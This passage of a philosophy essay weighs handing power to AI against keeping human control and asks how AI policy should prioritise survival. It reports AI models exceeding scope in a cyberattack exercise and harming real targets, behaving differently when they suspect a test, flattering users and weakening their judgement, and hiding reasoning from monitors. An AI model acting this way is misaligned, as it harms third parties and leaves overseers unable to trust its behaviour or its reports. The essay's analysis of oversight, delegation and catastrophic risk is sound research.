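The chess comparison also leaves out that beginners trust Carlsen because they can see him win, even though they may not understand his moves. Moral decisions have no such visible result. Bentham's Bulldog expects the most valuable advice from AI to be the advice people most resist, since people have already made the changes they find easy. But then a wise system and a subtly defective one might both recommend things that appalled people, and the advice alone would not show which system was which. People would need other evidence about the systems' motives.

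The insurance argument is entirely instrumental, so it would no longer apply if people could be certain that a system was trustworthy and would stay that way.

### Choosing ends as well as reaching them

People also use control to change their aims. A monk may lose faith after twenty years, and an entrepreneur may decide that the business was never worth the long hours. A system that perfectly served their old aims would then serve them badly. Bentham's Bulldog tries to avoid this problem by choosing systems that keep reflecting, and adds that people have reason to do what they would want if they knew more. For example, someone about to drink a poisoned liquid has reason not to, even if they don't know about the poison.

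The poison example is convincing because the drinker already wants to live and is only wrong about the drink. It is less clear what a system should do when reflection would change a person's basic aims. The monk might reject religion after reading one set of books and become more devout after reading another. If neither result is clearly what the monk really thinks, a system that acted on one of them would be choosing for the monk. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) holds that each person has to discover their own values, and that an AI system that substitutes its own value judgements risks disempowering its user, however good its intentions.

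This reason for control can be instrumental or final, depending on whether people value choosing their aims as a way to find the right ones or for its own sake. Someone who only wants the right aims should welcome a system that is better at finding them. But even a perfect system could not do the choosing for someone who wants their aims to be their own.

### A kind master is still a master

Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that freedom is non-domination, so people are unfree if somebody else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. The slave of a kind master may do as they please all day, but only because the master lets them. By this standard, people would be unfree under a benevolent AI system that they could not overrule.

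Pettit thinks non-domination is a primary good in Rawls's sense. People who live at someone else's mercy cannot plan with confidence, and they have to flatter the powerful and guess their moods. These reasons are instrumental, and a perfectly trustworthy AI system might remove them, since flattering it would achieve nothing. But people would still be subordinate to it. Anyone who objects to that even when it brings no disadvantages is treating non-domination as valuable for its own sake.

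The conditions for a handoff make it harder to remove the insecurity. Bentham's Bulldog wants the systems to keep revising their values, so people who approved of the values at the handoff could not count on them a century later. The systems would closely resemble Pettit's kind master, because a ruler that is kind now may later change its mind about what it owes its subjects. Fixing the values permanently would solve this problem, but it would also be a form of lock-in, which Bentham's Bulldog opposes.

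Human control over AI could also be a form of domination. In *A new control problem?* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm questions the assumption that more control over AI is always better. Self-control is a virtue, but it is wrong to want complete control over another person. Nyholm argues that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is to want complete control over it, at least because of what the wish symbolises. If some AI systems were conscious, the problem would be more than symbolic, because humans who could rewrite or delete them at will would dominate them, even if those humans treated them kindly.

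Keeping complete power over AI systems that may matter morally is one way to protect people's control over their own lives. Nyholm's doubt applies to this method, not to the goal. Developers could reduce the conflict by trying not to build conscious systems for jobs such as running a power grid. If conscious systems existed anyway, a fair arrangement might give them some share in government. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving digital minds political rights and expects them eventually to make nearly all decisions, because there would be so many of them. But if each mind had one vote, whoever could copy minds most cheaply could create a majority.

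### Taking part for its own sake

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that people rightly care about how a decision is made as well as its result. A cancer patient wants an accurate diagnosis and may not mind whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. But even if a robot judge's sentences were less biased than a human judge's, something would be missing, because the robot would not be the defendant's fellow citizen and could not answer for its decision as a human judge can.

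Tasioulas also thinks that a good life consists largely of succeeding at worthwhile activities. A government could make people feel happy by putting a drug in the water supply, but those people would not have achieved anything. He values democracy partly because citizens who know different things make better decisions together, an instrumental reason that a well-informed AI system might make obsolete. He also values democracy for its own sake, because taking part affirms people's status as free and equal members of a community, and no steward could take part on their behalf.

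Tasioulas also argues that AI would not always decide better, because many values have no common scale and a decision can have several reasonable answers but no best one. Suppose a town must choose between keeping its old market and building a library on the site. An AI more intelligent than the townspeople might find that the soil is contaminated, which would matter to everyone. But if both plans are sound, there may be no better answer for it to find, and if it made the choice, the townspeople would lose the chance to decide what kind of town they want.

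Not everybody values participation this highly. Tasioulas himself mentions a poll in which 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI. The monk may see nothing degrading in obeying an abbot. To accept the appeal to participation, people have to accept part of a conception of the good, as they do to accept Frick's claim that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake.

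### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Governments, companies and cultural institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. This dependence has limited dictators, and it also limits companies, which need workers, and film studios, which need writers and actors. As AI comes to do these jobs better and more cheaply than people, institutions have less reason to keep people satisfied.

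Humans can gradually lose control without any AI system rebelling. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to competitors that did not, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Problems in one part of society also make problems in another harder to solve. If voters tried to protect their jobs, companies could spend some of their profits from automation on lobbying and advertising against them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its developer's intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a plausible and concrete plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

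Losing relative power does not have to make people worse off. Aristocrats lost much of their influence during the Industrial Revolution, but many still lived well. Retired people live on their savings without working, and perhaps all humans could do the same. Suppose humans and AI systems each own half of the world's wealth, and human wealth grows by 3 per cent a year while AI wealth grows by 6 per cent. After a century, humans would be about 19 times as rich but would own only about 5 per cent of the total.

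They could enjoy that wealth only if land and energy were affordable and the courts still protected human property. Retired people can rely on the courts partly because they vote, and partly because judges and police officers expect to retire too. AI systems that ran the courts would need some other reason to protect people who had little to offer them.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is instrumental, and a good steward might protect people without needing anything from them. But the argument means that people would have to trust a whole economy and system of government, not just an AI model. Bentham's Bulldog also worries about AI systems that only maximise profit, and sees the alternative as a handoff to morally scrupulous systems. That handoff is attractive only if people can tell which systems are scrupulous.

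### Could people verify that an AI system is trustworthy?

*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the task as controlling an AI system's motivations well enough to prevent it from going rogue even when it could succeed. A permanent handoff would put the system in a position where developers could not stop it. They cannot safely run as many trials under those conditions as they can while they are still able to stop the system.

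Some evidence about current models is encouraging. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) compared what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would want after ideal reflection. Evhub thought the choice between them would be close and would probably pick Claude, but remained very worried about future systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten. They also worked on tests the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Progress of this kind depends on having a benchmark for the problem, and nobody has a benchmark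 for whether a system would govern well for a thousand years.

Other evidence counts against the claim that AI systems are already more virtuous than people. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulations. The model often decided on poor grounds that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar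 results in models from other companies. A system that can identify the right action may still not take it, so doing well on a philosophy test is weak evidence of virtue.

Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no other case of similar severity. But an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four, and the people searching relied on AI to do most of the reading.

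Developers also have trouble learning how a system behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot guarantee good behaviour. When UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

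Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. If every test is informative, we can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them and behaved well only for that reason, just 40 are informative, and the same confidence only rules out rates above about 7 per cent. This is the worst case, because a model that suspects a test may still act as it would have otherwise.

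Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness that it is being tested affects its choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that evidence from inside the model linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

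Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, is similarly cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Handing control to an AI would require it to have good character in situations unlike any in training. Lindsey also expects that reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. A reliable method would do more to justify trust than any number of ordinary tests.

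Outsiders have even less evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone undetected, but lists as a limitation that models might recognize tests without this being detected. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Voters considering a permanent transfer of power to AI would need inspectors with much better access.

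### What people's approval reveals

Sharma and colleagues give a reason to doubt that people can judge whether to trust AI systems by how satisfied they are with them. They used AI models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or take over decisions that depend on their values. On a sample that people also rated, more than 95 per cent of the main model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings on a four-level scale.

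Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations daily. The rate of moderate or severe risk was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1 per cent in software development. In 0.018 per cent of all conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their values. Some later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them.

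In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. These conversations seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues are unsure why. People may like being told they are right, or they may just like to defer. Either way, people could be pleased with an AI system that was weakening their ability to judge it.

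Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested whether AI models support people's ability to shape their own future. They gave 25 models 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours, and another model marked the answers out of ten. The average scores, as percentages, were low to moderate:

| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respecting a user's unusual values | 42.1% |
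| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaving important life decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Helping a student learn without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Declining to become a user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |
| Asking about crucial missing information | 24.2% |

A comparison with 468 human raters moderately supported the scoring. But the scores depend on debatable assumptions, since an experienced user may prefer getting a quick answer to being asked a question, and the tests covered only single replies from models that are now old. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 per cent on declining close relationships, but Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. Even if people had good reason to trust one version of an AI system, they would therefore have to check the next one.

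### Revocable delegation and permanent handoff

People who are unsure about an AI system can give it power while keeping the ability to take it back. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that an early handoff should ideally be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. But they argue that human rule is not the safer starting point, because AI systems could return power to humans just as humans could pass it to AI, and humans have often locked in harmful institutions. This overlooks that people can give power to a willing AI system but need its cooperation to take power back if it is more capable than they are.

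Suppose a permanent handoff is worth 100 if the system is trustworthy and −100 if it is not, while human rule is worth 50. If people are 80 per cent sure of the system, the handoff has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, so it is better than human rule. Now suppose people can recall an untrustworthy system and return to human rule before it does much damage, and *r* is the probability that they succeed. The expected value becomes

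0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (50*r* − 100 × (1 − *r*)) = 60 + 30*r*.

A recall that always worked would raise the value to 90, while one that worked a tenth of the time would raise it only to 63. The same reasoning supports delegation as well as control, since in this example even delegation with the less reliable recall is better than permanent human rule.

Keeping *r* high would be hard. People who have not run a hospital or a tax office in thirty years may no longer know how, and an untrustworthy system has reason to behave well until nobody can remove it. Governments could make each delegation expire unless people renewed it, pay some people to keep practising the work, and hold the means of enforcing a recall outside the system's control. For decisions that must be made too fast for human review, such as blocking a cyberattack, people could set limits beforehand and examine the results later.

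People would also have reason to seize the power of recall. A general who alone could switch off the government would be close to a dictator, so a recall should require several independent bodies to agree. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a similar safeguard for the handoff itself, requiring leading models from different companies to agree on a plan.

The two arrangements also differ in how much they preserve of what makes control valuable:

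| Reason for wanting control | Kind of value | Revocable delegation | Permanent handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance against misplaced trust | Instrumental | Kept while recall works | Lost |
| Revising one's ends | Instrumental or final | Largely kept | Depends on the system |
| Not having a master | Both | Kept if people can really overrule the system | Lost |
| Taking part in decisions | Final | Reduced | Mostly lost |

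A permanent handover would stop people from taking power back for bad reasons, which they might otherwise do, for example, because the system protected digital minds that they wanted to exploit. Someone who fears this more than misjudging the system's character could reasonably want to abolish the recall. But they would have to be extremely confident in the system. The entrepreneur would not sell the company to a buyer on the evidence now available about AI models, and has no reason to accept less evidence for a handover that also covers everyone else.

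## What giving survival priority in AI policy could mean

A government that keeps humans in charge of AI still has to decide how much to sacrifice for a lower risk of extinction. Every aim depends on survival, which shows how bad extinction would be but not how much people should give up to make it slightly less likely. Every aim depends on food too, and nobody tries to get as much food as possible. After supper a monk goes to pray, and an entrepreneur with a full larder spends the next pound on the business. Losing all their food would be a disaster for both of them, but one more loaf is worth very little to either.

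The comparison with food is imperfect, because people can have all the food they need but can't have complete safety from extinction. Reducing the risk of extinction from 2 to 1 per cent prevents as many deaths on average as reducing it from 10 to 9 per cent, but the two reductions usually differ in cost. Some early precautions are cheap, such as better locks on laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, while later ones may cost far more and achieve less. People can therefore value equal reductions equally and still have good reason to stop paying for more at some point.

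### Four forms of priority

Someone who wants survival to have priority in AI policy could mean at least four things:

- **Lexical priority.** Any reduction in the risk of extinction, however small, outweighs every other benefit.
- **Extra weight.** Preventing a death from extinction counts for more than preventing a death on the roads, perhaps ten times more, but a large enough benefit of another kind can still outweigh it.
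- **A threshold.** The risk has to be below some level, such as 1 in 10,000 a year. Once it is, safety competes with other aims on equal terms.
- **A constraint on gambling.** Nobody may stake humanity's existence for certain purposes, such as profit. Jonas's ban is a strict version.

Giving survival lexical priority would require a policy that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, even if it meant giving up every other public good, including clean air, street lighting, courts and basic research. With 8 billion people alive, that reduction would prevent only 0.008 deaths on average.

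A defender could reply that the case is unrealistic, because a world without courts or research would be in more danger. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, describe good institutions as "all-purpose goods" that help with pandemics, international crises and climate change alike. This reply justifies keeping courts and laboratories, but not theatres and football pitches, since a government could always spend that money on a tiny reduction in risk. Rawls gave the basic liberties lexical priority on the assumption that a society can fully secure them and then turn to other matters. He warned that if the first principle in such a ranking can never be fully satisfied, the later ones will never come into play. The risk of extinction will never be zero, so survival is a poor candidate for this kind of priority. Survival and control also cannot both come first. If survival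 did, people would have to give up any amount of control for the slightest gain in safety.

The other forms of priority avoid this result but have difficulties of their own:

| Form of priority | The one-in-a-trillion policy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Required | Other aims never get a turn |
| Extra weight | Rejected unless the weight is enormous | Choosing the weight |
| Threshold | Rejected unless it brings the risk below the line | Choosing the line |
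| Constraint | Neither required nor forbidden | No guidance on dangers that nobody created for gain |

A threshold that sounds strict can also allow a lot of risk over time. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of extinction would be about 1 per cent over a century and nearly 10 per cent over a thousand years. A threshold cannot be applied without an estimate of the risk, so some writers prefer rules that do not need probabilities.

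### Bostrom's maxipok rule

In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom proposed maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people who want to do good impartially, not as an absolute principle, because there are other moral ends.

Maxipok adds two things to the instrumental argument, one of which is a premise about scale. The monk, the socialist and the entrepreneur each have a reason to protect survival, and its strength depends on their own aims. Bostrom instead counts all the people who could ever live. He calculated that if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives on average (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸).

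On this premise, the one-in-a-trillion policy no longer looks absurd. Schmidt and Barrett report that Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of the expected number of future people run from 10¹⁴, if humanity stays on Earth, to 10⁴⁵. The policy would then be worth between 100 and 10³³ lives. Schmidt and Barrett recommend treating such figures "with a heavy grain of salt", and a government cannot decide what to spend from a range this wide. They also distinguish the claim that improving the long-term future is *among* the key moral priorities from the claim that it is *the* key priority. The second claim depends on something like Bostrom's premise, which the entrepreneur has no instrumental reason to accept.

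Maxipok also ignores differences between OK outcomes. Suppose one policy has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and leads to a future worth 40 if it succeeds, while another has an 88 per cent chance and leads to a future worth 60. If both futures count as OK, maxipok favours the first policy, although its expected value is 36 and the second policy's is 52.8. The rule works well only when the gap between OK outcomes and catastrophes is much larger than the gaps among OK outcomes, and MacAskill's figures for Surviving and Flourishing suggest that this may not be the case.

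### When high risk makes safety worth less

People who want to give survival priority often argue that the risk is very high. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that reducing a risk can be less valuable when the risk is high, because a civilisation in constant danger will probably not last long even if it avoids the present threat.

His simplest model gives every century the same value and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity can then expect (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* more centuries, which is 4 if the risk is 20 per cent and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent. Getting through the present century secures that century and whatever is likely to follow, or 1 ÷ *r* centuries in all. A precaution that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through by *f* × *r*. Its value is therefore

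*f* × *r* × (1 ÷ *r*) = *f* centuries,

whatever the risk was. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century at 20 per cent and at 0.2 per cent. If we compare reductions of the same absolute size, pessimism makes them less valuable. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth 50 years when the risk is 0.2 per cent a century, but only six months when it is 20 per cent.

The future may also get better as it goes on. Thorstad considers versions in which the value of a century grows in proportion to the time that has passed, or to its square. The table shows what removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth, in units of the present century's value:

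| Value of later centuries | Risk of 20% a century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows steadily | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

Reducing the risk to human survival has enormous expected value only under optimistic assumptions about that risk. If the risk were 20 per cent per century and every century had equal value, even a precaution that lowered it to 18 per cent in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of one century's value.

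Thorstad thinks pessimists can best defend astronomical value with the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the risk were 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth 20 centuries. If the dangerous period lasted ten centuries, the same reduction would be worth about 2.8. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported. If advanced AI made it true by preventing wars and pandemics, the arrangement that kept the risk so low for a thousand centuries would have to be extraordinarily stable, and that kind of stability also makes lock-in possible.

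The objection is strong against the claim that survival has astronomical value, but much weaker against the ordinary case for safety. Reducing a 20 per cent risk of extinction by a tenth, to 18 per cent, would save on average 160 million of the people now alive, even if humanity died out the century after.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If people will pay $1,000 on average to reduce their own risk by 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 of them will together pay $10 million for a measure that prevents one death on average. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation currently sets it at $14.2 million in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates for changes in prices and incomes.

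Reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would prevent 34,000 deaths on average among 340 million Americans. At the official figure, this is worth

34,000 × $14.2 million ≈ $483 billion,

or $1,420 per person, without counting foreigners or future generations. By the same method, the one-in-a-trillion reduction is worth about $4,800 to the whole country. A government would have to give extinction more than a billion times the usual weight to justify sacrificing even one year's federal budget of about $6 trillion for it.

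In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use this method to argue that the United States spends far too little on prevention. They combine published estimates of the danger from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and arrive at a 17 per cent chance that a catastrophe will kill at least 5 billion people in the next century. For the average American, this means about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

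They then propose a set of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including research on AI safety, prototype vaccines, and a network to detect new pathogens in waste water. They expect these measures to reduce the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 180,000 American lives on average. Even if each life is valued at $7 million, the government's lowest figure in 2021, and the benefit is discounted at a steep 7 per cent a year for ten years, it comes to $646 billion. About 80 per cent of that would go to Americans who are already alive. On assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

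The weakest figure is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is their own judgement. They defend it by asking readers to picture a vast number of worlds like ours and claiming that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. On the cautious assumptions, the precautions would fail the test if they reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 points. The margin is therefore fairly small, although some of the measures would also pay for themselves by preventing ordinary pandemics.

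The method works for small risks, but it would price a one-percentage-point reduction in risk at $142,000 per person, which is more than many people have. It would also set a lower price on the survival of people in poorer countries, because they can afford to pay less. Anyone drawn to Rawls should object to using such prices to divide protection between countries.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately avoid Bostrom's premise. They say the argument from future generations "overshoots" because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that accepted it might cut pensions, medical care, parks and sport, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would not support such a government for long. Shulman and Thornley consider this both a moral and a practical objection.

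They also argue that people who care most about the distant future would lose little by accepting cost-benefit analysis. Their reasons are that the best precautions already pass a cost-benefit test and that each precaution leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered disease spreads and a 10 per cent chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research that halved the chance of spread would remove half a percentage point. But if better detection had already halved the chance that a spreading disease destroys civilisation, safer research would remove only a quarter of a point.

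One exception is a refuge where a few survivors could rebuild, which would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens pay for refuges out of moral concern. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. This seems a fair way to fund something that matters much more on some conceptions of the good than on others. The socialist who cares deeply about later generations can try to persuade the entrepreneur to contribute, but cannot assume that everyone already has a reason to.

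### How experts rank the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. It was a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's reasons between rounds and can revise their answers. They gave these average probabilities that a risk would cause catastrophic harm, first if governments and companies took no new precautions and then if they took practical, cost-effective ones:

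| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The top band, "catastrophic", started at a million deaths (about one person in 8,000), $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy, so it included harms far short of extinction. The death and dollar thresholds are far from equivalent, since a million deaths would count as $14.2 trillion at the official American value of a life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, and that forecasters in one tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly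 3 per cent.

Experts in the survey rated power centralisation among the five most severe of 24 risks, and their estimate for it stayed above 10 per cent even with precautions. Loss of human agency, a separate item in the survey's classification, was not among those five. Its estimate with precautions was between 5 and 10 per cent, since all 24 risks stayed at 5 per cent or more and only five stayed above 10. The experts therefore seem to worry more about a few people taking control than about people gradually losing it to machines. But many of them had volunteered for the study, and they rated only the risks they specialised in, so their estimates may be too high.

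Saeri and colleagues add that under many risk management frameworks, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years would count as "intolerable" and probably require action. A threshold like this is one way to give survival priority. A government that adopted one could spend heavily on AI safety without believing that safety outweighs everything else, though it would need a much lower threshold for extinction than for a million deaths.

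### Six weeks of delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that the company wants to improve the model's security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if progress on safety is unsatisfactory.

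The delay gives safety extra weight, not lexical priority. In an essay two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is closer to a constraint.

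Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Its model suggests that the six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, probably a slight underestimate, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before companies use a new model to develop its successors:

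| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends for all leading companies | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. They point out that this is well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes to gain.

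A short delay can be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly and only people now alive count. If 170,000 people die each day and superintelligence would have saved all of them, which is a generous assumption, a three-day delay means 510,000 more deaths. With 8 billion people at risk, the delay would save as many lives in expectation as it loses if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 16,000. A 126-day delay would have to lower it by about 1 in 370. Nobody has shown that either delay would achieve this, and the benefit depends on what safety researchers do with the time.

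Lifland wants developers to avoid building AI that could end humanity until they are highly confident that they know how to build it safely. He thinks this would take many years and probably an agreement with China. If he is right, the most important precaution is also one of the most expensive, and Shulman and Thornley's claim that affordable measures would achieve nearly as much may not hold for AI. Even so, their method could support a costly slowdown. At the official value of a statistical life, a slowdown that cost the United States $1 trillion would be worth it if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 2 in 10,000.

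Amodei and Lifland could give survival the same weight and still disagree, because Amodei thinks careful companies can make the risk very small without stopping and Lifland doubts it. They also disagree about what rivals would do. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined an 80 per cent chance of things going well if Anthropic built advanced AI quickly and a 60 per cent chance if somebody else did. On those numbers, even a company that cared only about survival would keep building unless it could get its rivals to stop too.

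## Maximin and precautionary rules applied to AI catastrophe

A company can weigh an 80 per cent chance of things going well against a 60 per cent chance only if somebody supplies the numbers, and experts on advanced AI do not agree on any. Maximin does without them. It is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, explains it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner:

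| | If things go well | If things go badly |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | You receive $100 | Somebody shoots you |
| Option B | You receive $50 | Somebody slaps you on the wrist |

Someone who follows maximin looks only at the right-hand column and chooses B. If A carried a one in ten million chance of a bullet and B almost always led to the slap, A might be the better choice. The rule is more attractive when nobody has any idea how likely the bullet is.

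Rawls used maximin to argue for his principles of justice. The parties behind the veil of ignorance cannot tell how likely they are to end up poor, and each has only one life to gamble with. But he regarded maximin as a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and gave three conditions for using it:

1. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes.
2. The chooser cares little, if at all, about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
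3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) argues that governments should take precautions against the worst outcome when all three of these conditions hold. He added that the threats must be realistic, since otherwise any imagined disaster could justify any precaution. He thought climate change qualified, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Whether advanced AI qualifies is harder to judge.

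### Probabilities that experts dispute

Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein gives the example of an urn with 250 balls, some blue and some green, in undisclosed proportions. He doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10 per cent or 60 per cent.

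Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, replies that policymakers cannot avoid probabilities. A person at a crossing either steps into the road or waits, and either choice reveals a rough estimate of the danger. Similarly, a government that does nothing about AI is implicitly judging that precautions are not worth taking. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices, but that this does not show the dogs know the odds. Both points are right, because governments have to act on some view of the risk, but that view may still be poorly founded.

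Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, try to make the estimate more manageable by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four ways. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals might give them no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that try. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. (They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction too, and they look a few thousand years ahead.)

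To estimate the risk, they multiply the chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have already failed. The results for five imaginary forecasters are far apart:

| | Barriers succeed | Ban succeeds | Goals are safe | Oversight succeeds | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
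| Hopeful about AI's goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

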